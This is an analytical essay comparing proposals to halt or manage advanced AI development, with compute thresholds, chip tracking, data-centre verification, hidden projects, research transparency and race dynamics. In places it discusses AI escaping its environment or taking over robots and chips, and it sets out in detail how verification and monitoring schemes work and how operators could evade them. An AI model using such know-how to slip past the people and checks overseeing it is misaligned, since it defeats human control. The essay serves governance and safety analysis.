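### Twenty years of safety first

ControlAI assumes that AI could cause human extinction and looks for a response that would solve the problem for at least twenty years without one country imposing it on the others. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, ControlAI's founder describes the proposal as a plan for humanity to survive superintelligence and flourish.

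The plan has three phases. In the safety phase, countries immediately pass laws and set up institutions that stop anyone from building superintelligence for two decades. In the stability phase, they add international institutions so that rivalry between states or a rogue developer does not undo the national measures. In the flourishing phase, researchers learn to measure intelligence and to engineer AI systems that are safe by design. The aim is to end the halt with transformative AI under human control, rather than to ban it permanently.

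During the halt, AI systems have to meet four conditions:

- They do not improve other AI systems.
- They cannot break out of the environment their developers put them in.
- They are not "unbounded". A developer needs a safety case, which is a solid argument that the system will not use its dangerous capabilities.
- They stay below superhuman level at general tasks.

The blogger starship006 (2024) considers these conditions fairly burdensome and expects the policies that enforce them to be unpopular. The ban on AI improving AI is the most contested. It would block an intelligence explosion, but it would also affect AI companies' common practice of using their own systems to write code. ControlAI tried to narrow the ban by applying it only to "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by programmers. This exempts ordinary software but still covers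 ChatGPT and most other useful AI products, because training finds their weights through optimisation. The ban would also rule out much of Plan A's work on alignment, in which contained AI systems help to build better ones.

A later and more practical document, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, describes how one country could enforce such rules. The government would turn its AI safety institute, which so far mainly studies AI, into an independent regulator that issues three kinds of licence. Developers would need a licence to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model. Cloud companies and data centres would need one if their machines can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. Anyone who builds an application on a licensed model would also need a licence, which would be granted automatically unless the application makes the model significantly more capable. The regulator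 could also act against dangerous systems below these thresholds by withdrawing licences, deleting the systems and bringing criminal charges.

A data centre at the second limit has about a hundred H100 chips and, running at full speed, would need a little over three years to perform 10²⁵ operations. A developer therefore could not evade the training licence by using a small data centre, because training would take too long, though it might try to link several secretly.

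ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* would have individual countries pass their own laws first, then build enough agreement and pressure for a treaty. Kokotajlo has come to a similar view, that America should regulate itself before it invites China to follow. But a country that goes first may lose its lead before anyone joins it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

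*A Narrow Path* also provides for an international laboratory, GUARD, and would ban its competitors. This would end the race between laboratories, but it would put the most advanced AI in one institution. Whether the plan avoids the despotic side of the corridor would then depend on how the member states govern the laboratory.

### Tools without AGI

Aguirre bases his limit on the type of system. He treats AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. An autonomous system pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each one, a general system can do a wide range of tasks, and an intelligent one does its tasks very well. He sees the danger in systems that have a high degree of all three, because they could replace the people who are supposed to control them.

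Many valuable systems lie outside the intersection. A program that predicts protein shapes can beat every biologist at that task but can't do anything else. A self-driving car acts on its own, but only on roads. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject is general and fairly intelligent, but it responds only when prompted. Aguirre argues in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay, that society can have all the benefits of AI without the risks if "AI remains a human tool". He would block uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence while building many other kinds of AI, along with the institutions to manage them.

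The claim that tool AI would provide "all" the benefits is too strong, because a hundred thousand copies of an autonomous researcher could do work that tools waiting for instructions would not. But tool AI has a political advantage. People who direct the machines can still strike or refuse an order, while Plan A's citizens lose that power once they live on a dividend.

The boundary is also hard to enforce, because each of the three properties comes in degrees and a developer can add autonomy to a finished model by connecting it to software that lets it act repeatedly. A regulator that allowed very intelligent chatbots would have to stop anyone from turning them into agents.

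Aguirre would therefore supplement the definition with global limits on the computing power used to train and run AI. Hardware in the chips would report their use to a national custodian and an international agency, and a chip could require fresh permission after a set amount of work. The agency would agree on the limits with its member states, and the states would give the limits legal force. The agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved, or raise them if that became safe, for example because developers could offer provable guarantees. Nobody can offer such guarantees for today's large models, whose inner workings are mostly opaque, so the halt would have no foreseeable end date.

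### A draft for diplomats

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it, so they limit training compute instead. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data for review and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors must be on site, and both must approve the training in writing before it starts. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal unless the parties grant an exception for a use such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

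The upper threshold is strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the compute it allows, and the largest training runs of that year took roughly five hundred times as much as the threshold. Between fifty and a hundred existing models already exceeded the threshold. The draft doesn't try to recall them, since the weights of many are public, but it forbids training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

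The authors chose a low limit partly because better algorithms will achieve more with each operation. They point out that earlier arms treaties also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

To make the thresholds enforceable, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Governments would not take ownership of the chips. Large data centres could stay where they are under inspection, while the owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s could reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in roughly two years.

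One reader of the draft objected that a limit of sixteen chips was too low, because a cluster of that size would take almost two thousand years to match the largest existing training run. He suggested about sixty-four. The disagreement is mostly about which systems are dangerous. He thought models of the current size had proved tolerable, whereas the proposal is meant to leave a wide margin below them.

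The research ban is harder to define. It covers work that leads towards superintelligence and work that would undermine verification, for example by making powerful AI possible on a few chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative, because algorithms would otherwise keep improving after computing power stopped growing. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough for governments to interview them and protect whistleblowers among them. When readers asked what exactly would be illegal, one author replied that they did not yet have good answers. This gap is serious because a vague ban could deter harmless research and still leave room for a determined government to cheat.

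An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, relied on a powerful central authority. The newer version leaves most of the checking to America and China. The two countries also form the initial Executive Council, which acts only by consensus. A technical body runs the system from day to day, and either country can veto its decisions.

This arrangement makes it hard to end the halt carelessly, because both governments would have to agree to raise the limits. It also makes it hard to tighten the rules. If researchers discovered a much more efficient way of training AI, the head of the technical body could lower the thresholds at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. A country that hoped to profit from the discovery could let the change lapse by withholding its approval.

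The restrictions have to cover the whole world eventually. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt by the United States and China alone would last only a couple of years before another country caught up. States that joined could own and buy AI chips under supervision, while members would cut off states that didn't join. Persistent violators would face sanctions and, eventually, action to disrupt their AI projects.

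The proposed halt would begin with transparency and confidence-building and add stronger measures as political support grows. Governments could also bring in the chips in stages, starting with data centres of more than 100,000 chips in the first ten days and continuing with those above 10,000 in the next thirty. A slower schedule is easier for inspectors but gives anyone cheating more time to hide things.

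The agreement would last as long as necessary, which could mean decades. Before ending it, governments might require a field of alignment research that had solved problems reliably for years, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. World leaders could add other conditions, such as a solution to mass unemployment. AI development would then resume in a cautious, globally monitored project.

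### Four sets of rules compared

| | What it forbids | What stays allowed | Who enforces it | How long it lasts | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence, AI that improves AI, AI that can escape, AI without a safety case | Licensed AI that meets the four conditions | National regulators, then an international system | At least 20 years | A science of intelligence and engineering methods that keep transformative AI under human control |
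| Aguirre | Systems high in autonomy, generality and intelligence together; compute use above a global cap | Tool AI | National governments and an international agency | Open-ended | Very strong safety guarantees, such as proofs |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research towards superintelligence | Existing models, small training runs, approved medium-sized ones, narrow applications | Mainly America and China, through a joint council | As long as necessary, possibly decades | Proven alignment methods, protection against misuse, and agreement between the two governments |
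| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Intelligence explosions; capabilities above a shared ceiling | Stronger AI each year up to expert level; open research | America and China, each regulating its own companies | About a decade | Very high confidence that expert-level AI is aligned |

MIRI's draft and Plan A differ most sharply over research, since the draft forbids much of what Plan A would require companies to publish. Governments that began with a halt could later open up research and let capabilities rise. If they began with Plan A instead, they could still ban new work after five years, but the best algorithms would already be public knowledge. This favours starting with a halt for anyone undecided between the two plans, provided that the halt itself does no lasting damage.

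The last column shows a difficulty that the halts share. MIRI's conditions include a long record of success in alignment, but during a halt researchers would build that record on fairly weak systems, and the worst failures may appear only in stronger ones. Aguirre's proofs would avoid this problem if researchers could produce them. Without them, researchers would have to run some cautious experiments with stronger AI before they could be fully confident in its safety, whichever plan governments had chosen.

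### Does a halt need an exit plan?

The usual objection to Plan S is that the agreement will break down before the world is ready to continue. *AI 2040 Plan S*, an apparently machine-made and therefore unreliable podcast script, attributes this view to the scenario's authors. It says Plan S slows progress at least tenfold and makes research on AI algorithms as taboo as human cloning, but the deal would plausibly collapse within a decade. The world might then restart from a better position, or from a war or with a large stock of computing power ready for use. If the deal held, the next step would probably amount to Plan A.

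Even a small yearly risk of collapse adds up over a long halt, which supports the worry about time. If an agreement has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years but only a 21 per cent chance of lasting thirty. At 2 per cent a year, the figures are 82 and 55 per cent. Nobody knows the real risk, and it wouldn't stay constant. Years of successful inspections could strengthen an agreement, while cheaper hardware or a new leader could weaken it. One defender of Plan A reports that such agreements often break down in war games he and his colleagues have run. That is some evidence, but the results depend largely on the players' assumptions about how governments behave.

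A halt may also make covert projects more valuable, because the open projects stand still. If a government hid 100,000 chips under Plan A, the open projects would have far more computing power and keep improving, so the secret one would stay behind. One Plan A author imagines a halt in which, by 2040, a hidden group has made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and is a few years from automating AI research, while diplomats are still arguing about how to resume development. Scher and colleagues concede much of this. They write that world leaders may have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that merely suspected such a project might abandon the agreement.

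The remaining argument for a managed slowdown is that alignment researchers need stronger AI to study and to assist them, as they have in Plan A. A ban on AI research would slow their work too, so a twenty-year halt might achieve less than ten years of controlled progress. The difference depends on whether alignment mainly needs time to think or capable systems to study.

MIRI responds that the systems in question are already too dangerous. There may be no AI that is both strong enough to solve the problem and safe enough to trust. Plan A relies on an intermediate level of capability at which people can contain a system and still get honest and useful research out of it. Scher and colleagues think that early AGI is unlikely to be aligned or controllable in this way, and that developers would struggle to know if it were. They accept that the approach might work with much more caution than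 the field shows today, but call it an irresponsible gamble.

MIRI also objects to stopping late. Once a system that can automate AI research exists, restricting new training is no longer enough, because someone could run the existing system. Inspectors would have to supervise how people use AI as well as how they build it. MIRI would therefore halt development before such systems exist, while Plan A continues well past that point and pauses at the level of the best human experts. The two proposals differ on whether to develop AI between these levels.

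Supporters of a halt say that it can end. MIRI wants superintelligence eventually, and its agreement sets up a council that could let development resume once developers made a convincing case for safety. Supporters also argue that if governments can raise a ceiling slowly in 2030, they might be able to do so in 2060. Plan A's defenders reply that this would be Plan A, carried out later and under an older treaty.

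Both points are fair, and they narrow the dispute. Supporters of a halt have described how it would end, but in much less detail than how it would begin. The AI Futures Project argues that most policy proposals do not hold up when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. Nobody has yet written such a story about the twentieth year of a halt. It would have to explain why leaders who had never seen the danger still supported the restrictions, and how rival governments agreed that it was time to resume development.

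Some supporters of a long halt want to use the time to make people more intelligent, for example through genetic engineering, so that they can work on alignment more effectively. Even if genetic engineering worked, the children would need about twenty years to grow up, and the halt that *A Narrow Path* proposes would end before most of them had started work.

### Dismantling the chip industry

An agreement is less likely to collapse if nobody gains much by leaving it, so one proposal is to destroy a large share of the existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories depend on. Specialist teams would also disperse, so that their practical knowledge would fade. The industry has few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most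 advanced processors.

Scher and colleagues take seriously the idea of eliminating the chips and their supply chain. As long as the chips exist, a country that abandons the agreement might build superintelligence before others could intervene. Without the chips and the supply chain, it might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure. Few leaders would start such a project, because their rivals would have that long to notice and stop it.

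The draft would nevertheless keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and it describes this as a compromise between safety and what governments might accept. It relies on good verification and the will to enforce the rules to stop a rogue state, but acknowledges that it may not strike the best balance. The factories also make chips for phones and other products, so closing them would hurt industries that have nothing to do with AGI.

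One of Plan A's authors grants that dismantling the supply chain could be as good as Plan A or better. He worries about chips that inspectors fail to find, which would matter more if nobody else had any. This danger would shrink over time, because AI chips usually last only a few years and a hidden group could not replace them without a hidden factory. Better algorithms would increase the danger, and dismantling the supply chain would fail if somebody found a way to develop advanced AI without specialised chips.

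### The price of stopping

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up beneficial AI, end America's technological lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. It would also create some openings for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course does. Compared with Plan A, the largest loss is probably the economic growth and medical progress of the 2030s, and some people would die of diseases that better AI would have cured. Narrow AI could provide some of that growth and progress, but nobody can say how much.

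A failed attempt would itself do harm. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* discusses the danger that badly executed restrictions provoke a backlash without making anyone safer, or let authoritarian governments gain ground, but it concludes that even limited or temporary restraint can do significant good. Researchers at MIRI likewise think that a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk, though it might not be enough. The possibility that a halt will collapse is therefore a reason to decide beforehand what to achieve during it, but not a decisive argument against trying.

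Plan A looks easier to pass into law, because companies could keep growing and selling better products under it, while they would unite against a halt. But voters who distrust AI may prefer a halt to a plan that automates nearly all work before 2040.

A government could postpone choosing between Plan A and MIRI's draft for a while, because both need America and China to talk, locate their chips and admit inspectors. The proposals differ when a company asks permission to train a system more capable than any that exists. Under Plan A, the two governments would agree if they were confident they could contain the new system, whereas under MIRI's draft they would refuse until researchers knew how to align it.

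## What must be monitored, and can it be?

Plan A and MIRI's draft both need the American and Chinese governments to know where the world's AI chips are and what those chips are doing. Neither government trusts the other, so each must be able to check the evidence for itself.

In these scenarios, monitoring would mostly target chips because the other ingredients of AI are much harder to track. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset in minutes and leave little trace. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) describe computing power as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and inspectors can count them.

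Monitoring has five steps: counting chips as factories make them, finding the ones already sold, inspecting the data centres that hold them, checking what those data centres compute, and searching for undeclared sites. A failure at an early step weakens every later one. Even inspectors who know exactly what happens in every declared data centre can miss an undeclared one.

### Counting and finding the chips

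New chips are the easiest to track. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could record each chip as it leaves and check that it arrives at a declared data centre.

The closest thing to this today is American export controls, which one government runs for its own purposes. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), Nvidia's advanced H200 chips must pass through an American testing laboratory on their way from Taiwan to China, so that the United States can collect a 25 per cent tariff. Officials could count them there. But the United States has little leverage to audit chips once they are in China, and some researchers estimate that Chinese buyers could purchase just under a million H200s under this policy. American controls also don't count chips that China makes for itself. A treaty would have to let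 each side's inspectors into the other's factories.

Finding the chips already sold is harder. In principle, inspectors could add up every chip the factories have ever shipped, subtract those that owners have declared or scrapped, and look for the rest. But even small errors in old sales records could hide many chips. In the *AI 2040* scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029. A 1 per cent error would leave two million of them unaccounted for, more than enough for a large secret project.

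Smuggling shows how incomplete the present records are. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting document nearly 300,000, so more than half of the median estimate is inferred.

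Tracing individual shipments accounts for far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million, or about 430 chips at roughly $31,000 each.

These figures show that the United States couldn't currently tell whether a Chinese declaration of its chips was complete. They don't show that China has a secret AI project, because many smuggled chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres. The Chinese government may know where they are, in which case it could declare them under an agreement.

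Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police combine supply records with mandatory reporting, electricity data, whistleblower tips and challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand access to a site its owner has not offered to show. Most of these methods already exist, but no treaty yet lets rival governments use them together to search for AI chips.

### Inspecting declared data centres

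Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about 99 per cent of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres owned by big companies. Governments could therefore ask those companies to declare their sites, and could ignore laptops and small servers. He describes the remaining 1 per cent as uncertain. It would matter much more if one government gathered it in one place than it does while scattered among thousands of owners.

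Satellites already provide a partial check on declarations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of Khazna's data centre in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis with the companies' announcements. It finds that the images did not always match the announcements, and that official building timelines and permits are not reliable enough to use alone.

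An image can show a new building or cooling equipment, but not which chips are inside or what they are computing. Inspectors would need to enter the building and install monitoring devices to find that out. Kokotajlo's group expects the initial hardware to cost less than ten billion dollars and to add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Even if the true costs were several times higher, money would not be the main obstacle.

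Military secrecy is likely to be a bigger obstacle to monitoring. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects that regulating mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons will be very difficult politically. Governments would probably also resist foreign inspections of their military data centres. Exempting these sites from an agreement would leave each side worried that the other was using them for forbidden work, but including them would require each side to reveal some of its most closely guarded secrets to a rival.

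### Telling training from use

Inference means running a finished model to answer questions. *AI 2040* would divide large data centres into two kinds. Research centres could train models and run experiments, under close observation. Inference centres could only run approved models for customers, whose conversations could mostly stay private. Inspectors would have to make sure nobody used an inference centre for training.

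When many chips train a model together, they constantly exchange large updates to its weights, whereas a chip answering questions (inference) mostly receives and sends text. The plan would therefore remove the fast network that connects racks (cabinets of chips) and limit the speed of the network that remains. At 10 megabytes per second, a rack would need more than a day to send one full update of a model with a trillion weights. Answering questions should fit within the limit, although video would need more bandwidth.

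The goal is to slow training about a thousandfold. In the most optimistic case, hidden chips make up 0.1 per cent of the world's total, so slowing the declared ones any further would gain little. It is unclear whether limiting communication speed alone could slow training that much. Researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, and one outside estimate, based on a much smaller model than today's best, put the slowdown at only about tenfold.

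The plan therefore also includes wiping each rack's memory at regular intervals and reloading only approved models, so that no rack could accumulate progress from training. An early test wipe took about 24 hours and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes of memory untouched. A contributor to the plan thinks moving the storage drives outside the racks could cut the time to 43 minutes. Even then, a data centre that stopped for 43 minutes every few hours would lose a noticeable share of its output.

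Larsen lists converting existing data centres to inference only among the work that most needs doing. Some of it is already in progress.

### Checking what a cluster runs

Some agreements would go beyond separating training from inference, and might allow only certain models or forbid certain uses. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that aggregate figures, such as a model's training compute or the share of chips used for training, reveal too little to rule out covert development. A data centre could train a prohibited model while reporting figures that comply with the agreement.

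MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a more detailed check, which would work roughly as follows:

1. Devices called network taps copy the data that enters and leaves groups of chips.
2. The operator commits to a record of this traffic, which it cannot alter later without the inspectors noticing.
3. The inspectors choose some entries at random.
4. A sealed facility with no outside connection repeats the chosen computations and compares the results.

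Random sampling reduces the computing power needed for checking. Suppose the sealed facility has 1 per cent of the data centre's computing power and needs ten times as much as the data centre to do each computation. It could check one entry in a thousand. An operator who made 1,000 false entries would have a 37 per cent chance of escaping detection, and one who made 5,000 would have less than a 1 per cent chance. As long as each entry records a small computation, 5,000 of them add up to very little training.

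The check works only if an honestly reported computation gives exactly the same result when the facility repeats it, but AI chips often produce tiny differences between runs. Existing software removes these differences. One company reports that it reduces performance by about 5 per cent, though the reduction might be larger on other companies' systems. The inspectors also need a rule that distinguishes training from inference when the program is unfamiliar. One recent proposal is to compare how much input and computation are needed. An approved model should be able to reproduce any answer from a few megabytes of input and a little computation, whereas a serious training run needs about a million times more of both. Other researchers are still checking whether this works.

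If inspectors trust the sealed facility because they built it, the operator will worry that it leaks secrets to them. The facility's designers could limit leaks to about a thousand bits per second, at which rate a model with a trillion weights would take some 250 years to leak. But a valuable research idea may fit into a paragraph and could leak almost immediately.

Zero-knowledge proofs might solve this. They use cryptography to prove that a computation was correct without revealing its contents. In small experiments, producing a proof took over a million times as long as the original computation. That overhead would be manageable if inspectors asked for a proof of only one word in a billion, but long conversations could increase it another ten-thousandfold. MIRI treats the proofs as an alternative for when the technology matures.

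Independent reviewers are cautiously optimistic about verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI (2025)* finds that states could eventually verify compliance through six largely independent approaches, including security features in the chips and separate devices attached to them. Harack also considers some approaches workable, and argues that research now would reduce their costs and security concerns. A government that wanted an agreement in 2029 would need to start testing the equipment well before then by having people try to defeat it.

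### How much could a hidden project do?

Inspecting declared sites cannot rule out a covert project. To find one, governments would have to look for missing chips, unexplained electricity use, unusual construction and researchers who suddenly change jobs. Five hundred thousand H100s would draw about 350 megawatts before cooling, as much as a mid-sized power station produces, though newer chips would need less power for the same work.

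Plan A estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that a well-run Chinese effort that began a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous proof. This assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for later detection. In the version of the story that follows such a project, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the open projects have about half of the world's 200 million for research, or 200 times as many.

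Kokotajlo concludes that a hidden project would progress too slowly to overtake the open ones within a couple of years, though it could do a great deal over decades. He adds that people who disagree should be even more worried about the present race. If a few hundred thousand chips were enough to reach superintelligence in two years, the largest companies could probably get there in a few months.

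This is a strong argument for an agreement, but a hidden project could still catch up during Plan A's pause in the mid-2030s, as it could during a halt.

The chance of finding the project in time therefore matters greatly. One of Plan A's authors thinks inspectors would very likely find a project with 500,000 chips, but he is more confident about the methods available by 2040 in the scenario. These include reliable lie detectors and AI auditors that can search private records without revealing them. Neither exists today in a form governments could rely on.

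Inspectors would have to find a hidden project quickly. If they had a 20 per cent chance of finding it each year, it would have only an 11 per cent chance of staying secret for ten years, but a 51 per cent chance of staying secret for three. Using several methods would improve the odds. If six independent methods each had a 30 per cent chance of finding the project, all six would fail only about 12 per cent of the time. The methods would not be fully independent, though, because a government that hid its chips well would probably also choose its staff carefully.

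Human sources can explain what sensors only detect. An engineer, for example, can reveal what a large electricity supply is for. Scher's group and Kokotajlo's both recommend protecting whistleblowers. Democracies can easily start this now, but it would be much harder in a state that punishes people who reveal its secrets, unless the agreement gave them a safe way to leave.

A group that secretly built a superior AI might still not gain a decisive advantage. One commenter on *AI 2040* argued that the group would probably still need to build robots, factories and weapons, which other countries would notice. That may be true, but Plan A also fills the world with robots and AI chips that the AI could try to take over, so it might not have to build many of its own.

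### Total research transparency

Research centres are the most dangerous sites in Plan A, because someone could start an intelligence explosion there. The AI Futures Project would open them to almost everyone, a policy it calls total research transparency.

The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, explains how this would work. Companies would still own the research centres, but American and Chinese monitors would record what happened inside. Model weights and some of the training data would go into a database that no human could read. Code, experiments and the AI systems' written reasoning would go into a second database, and anybody could request material from it. People could bid for a share of each centre's limited outgoing connection, and whatever they obtained would be published online. Outsiders could also pay to run their own experiments on the latest models.

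The connection would be limited to about one megabyte per second, partly to protect the weights. At that speed, someone could copy out a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, in less than twelve days. Alexander says copying the weights would take decades, which seems to require models about a thousand times larger or a much slower connection. The speed limit alone looks too weak, though publishing all outgoing data would help outsiders look for stolen weights.

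The supplement compares this policy with three alternatives:

| Policy | What outsiders learn | New large training runs | Estimated share of new algorithms that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all the research | Allowed | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments approve, with some parts removed | Allowed | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing; researchers and auditors may not leave | Allowed | About 14% |
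| Shutdown | There is no large-scale research to observe | Banned | Not applicable |

The percentages are very rough estimates by people who say they are not security experts. If the figures are right, moderate secrecy looks like a poor tradeoff. Filtered transparency would keep the public from checking the research, yet almost half of the new algorithms would still leak, mostly through researchers who remember them and go home at night. Stopping most of the leaks would mean confining those researchers for months or years.

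On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR argues for openness from her experience assessing whether AI companies might lose control of their systems. METR had to show in advance how each question related to that risk, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked, without seeing the blueprints. The companies' lawyers reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss the information. When more people saw it, they raised considerations that the group had missed.

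She argues that with full transparency, outside scientists would not have to know in advance which facts would matter. Enforcement would also become easier. A regulator could set a general principle without defining every exception, because researchers at rival companies would see violations and have good reason to report them. Companies would also find it much harder to train secret loyalties into AI systems that governments or armies depend on.

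Kokotajlo similarly argues that if auditors came once a month, a company could do something dangerous between visits, or persuade a few overworked officials that it was harmless. He argues that public records would let thousands of people notice the problem within days. This seems right for activities that experts can recognise as dangerous, though some dangerous research might look ordinary to all of them until it succeeded.

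The AI Futures Project's own scenario shows how publication could spread dangerous methods. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results on AI that learns continuously from its work. Because the research is public, people around the world quickly notice and debate the risk. But a hidden project would also learn that the approach works, and a later ban could not erase that knowledge. Keeping the weights secret provides some protection against terrorists, who could not remove a model's safety training without them, but much less against a state that can train its own models.

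Openness also gives away America's lead in algorithms. Kokotajlo calls this a serious concession to China and would compensate by preserving part of the American lead in computing power. Cotra expects the computing lead to shrink under Plan A too, and calls total transparency "a very tall order". She thinks a more limited system of outside auditors is more likely, and METR is working on one.

The supplement also mentions that if companies had to publish safety results at once, they might avoid research that could embarrass them, which could weaken the whole policy. Requiring certain tests would help, but it would not cover tests that only a company's own researchers would think of.

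*AI 2040* accepts these drawbacks because it treats bad regulation as a greater danger than covert projects. That judgement depends on how well an open debate would guide governments. If officials ignored the debate, the policy would still have helped covert projects, with much less benefit in return.

### Why thresholds wear out

Compute thresholds depend on a stable relationship between computing power and capability, but developers keep finding ways to achieve the same capability with less computing power. A limit that blocks a dangerous system today may therefore allow an equally capable one in a few years.

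MIRI's draft sets thresholds at 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and training below the lower one is unsupervised. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year. A model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP now will need 10²⁴/*r*ᵗ after *t* years. It will reach the lower threshold when *r*ᵗ = 100, which takes log(100)/log(*r*) years. After that, anyone could train the model without supervision.

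| Yearly factor *r* | Years until the model fits under 10²² FLOP | Compute needed after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 4 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 6 | 2.6 | 1 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| 16 | 1.7 | 1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| 60 | 1.1 | 1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |

The lowest rate is the easiest to support. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, estimates that larger training runs and better algorithms together multiply effective capability by 12 to 15 each year. If larger runs contribute a factor of four or five, algorithms contribute a factor of about three. The higher rates in the table are assumptions for testing the rule. They may be more realistic for copying an existing capability, because a developer can study published methods and train on a stronger model's answers. But the highest rate could not last long. After five years of 60-fold annual gains, a training run that now takes months would take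 about one second on a single H100.

Nobody knows how far the compute requirement could fall. By one rough estimate, a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 10²⁴ over thirty years. If this is even approximately right, a person can become an expert using no more computation than MIRI's upper limit allows. Researchers don't know how to train AI that efficiently, but the comparison suggests there could be a lot of room for improvement.

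Governments could lower the thresholds as algorithms improve, but only so far. A single H100 could reach a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP in a little over a day, so inspectors would have to watch individual chips, and the system would start to resemble the intrusive surveillance that Bostrom describes. If the threshold stays fixed, more models will exceed it as computing power gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP would rise from 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030. Inspectors would have many more models to examine, while other systems of equal ability stayed below the limit.

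This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as hardware. For the lower threshold to last twenty years, *r* would have to stay below about 1.26. Limits on chips would slow algorithmic progress somewhat, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas, but probably not enough. Governments would have to enforce a research ban mainly through interviews and whistleblowers, which are much less dependable than counting chips.

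The same formula can be used to estimate how long a hidden project might stay behind. With one two-hundredth of the open projects' computing power and access to the same algorithms, it would need about 4.8 years at *r* = 3, or three years at *r* = 6, to train what the open projects can train today. A long halt or pause would therefore give it time to catch up, unless algorithmic progress stopped too.

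Leaks affect how quickly this happens. If open research continued at *r* = 3 and the supplement's percentages applied to each year's progress, a hidden project's efficiency would grow about 40-fold in five years under total transparency, 13-fold under filtered transparency, and twofold under algorithmic security. Leaks are one of the main reasons Plan A relies on additional chips, which a hidden project cannot copy.

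## Why would rival states keep the agreement?

Inspectors can tell a government whether its rival is complying, but they can't give the rival a reason to comply. A state that signs Plan A or MIRI's draft still wants whatever made it race. The agreement lasts only if both governments and their successors keep finding it better than cheating or leaving.

### The motive to race

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in a race between America and China: either country might lose, the race might start a war, and humanity might lose control of the resulting AI. A government could agree that these dangers are real and still race, because stopping alone might let its rival win.

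*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that Rendall and his co-authors cite, models this problem as a game. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

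Suppose two teams know each other's ability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. It will prefer this to letting the leader win if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*. To stay ahead, the leader must therefore keep its safety level to at most Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, the safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If *e* falls to 0.4 and the teams' abilities stay the same, the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent.

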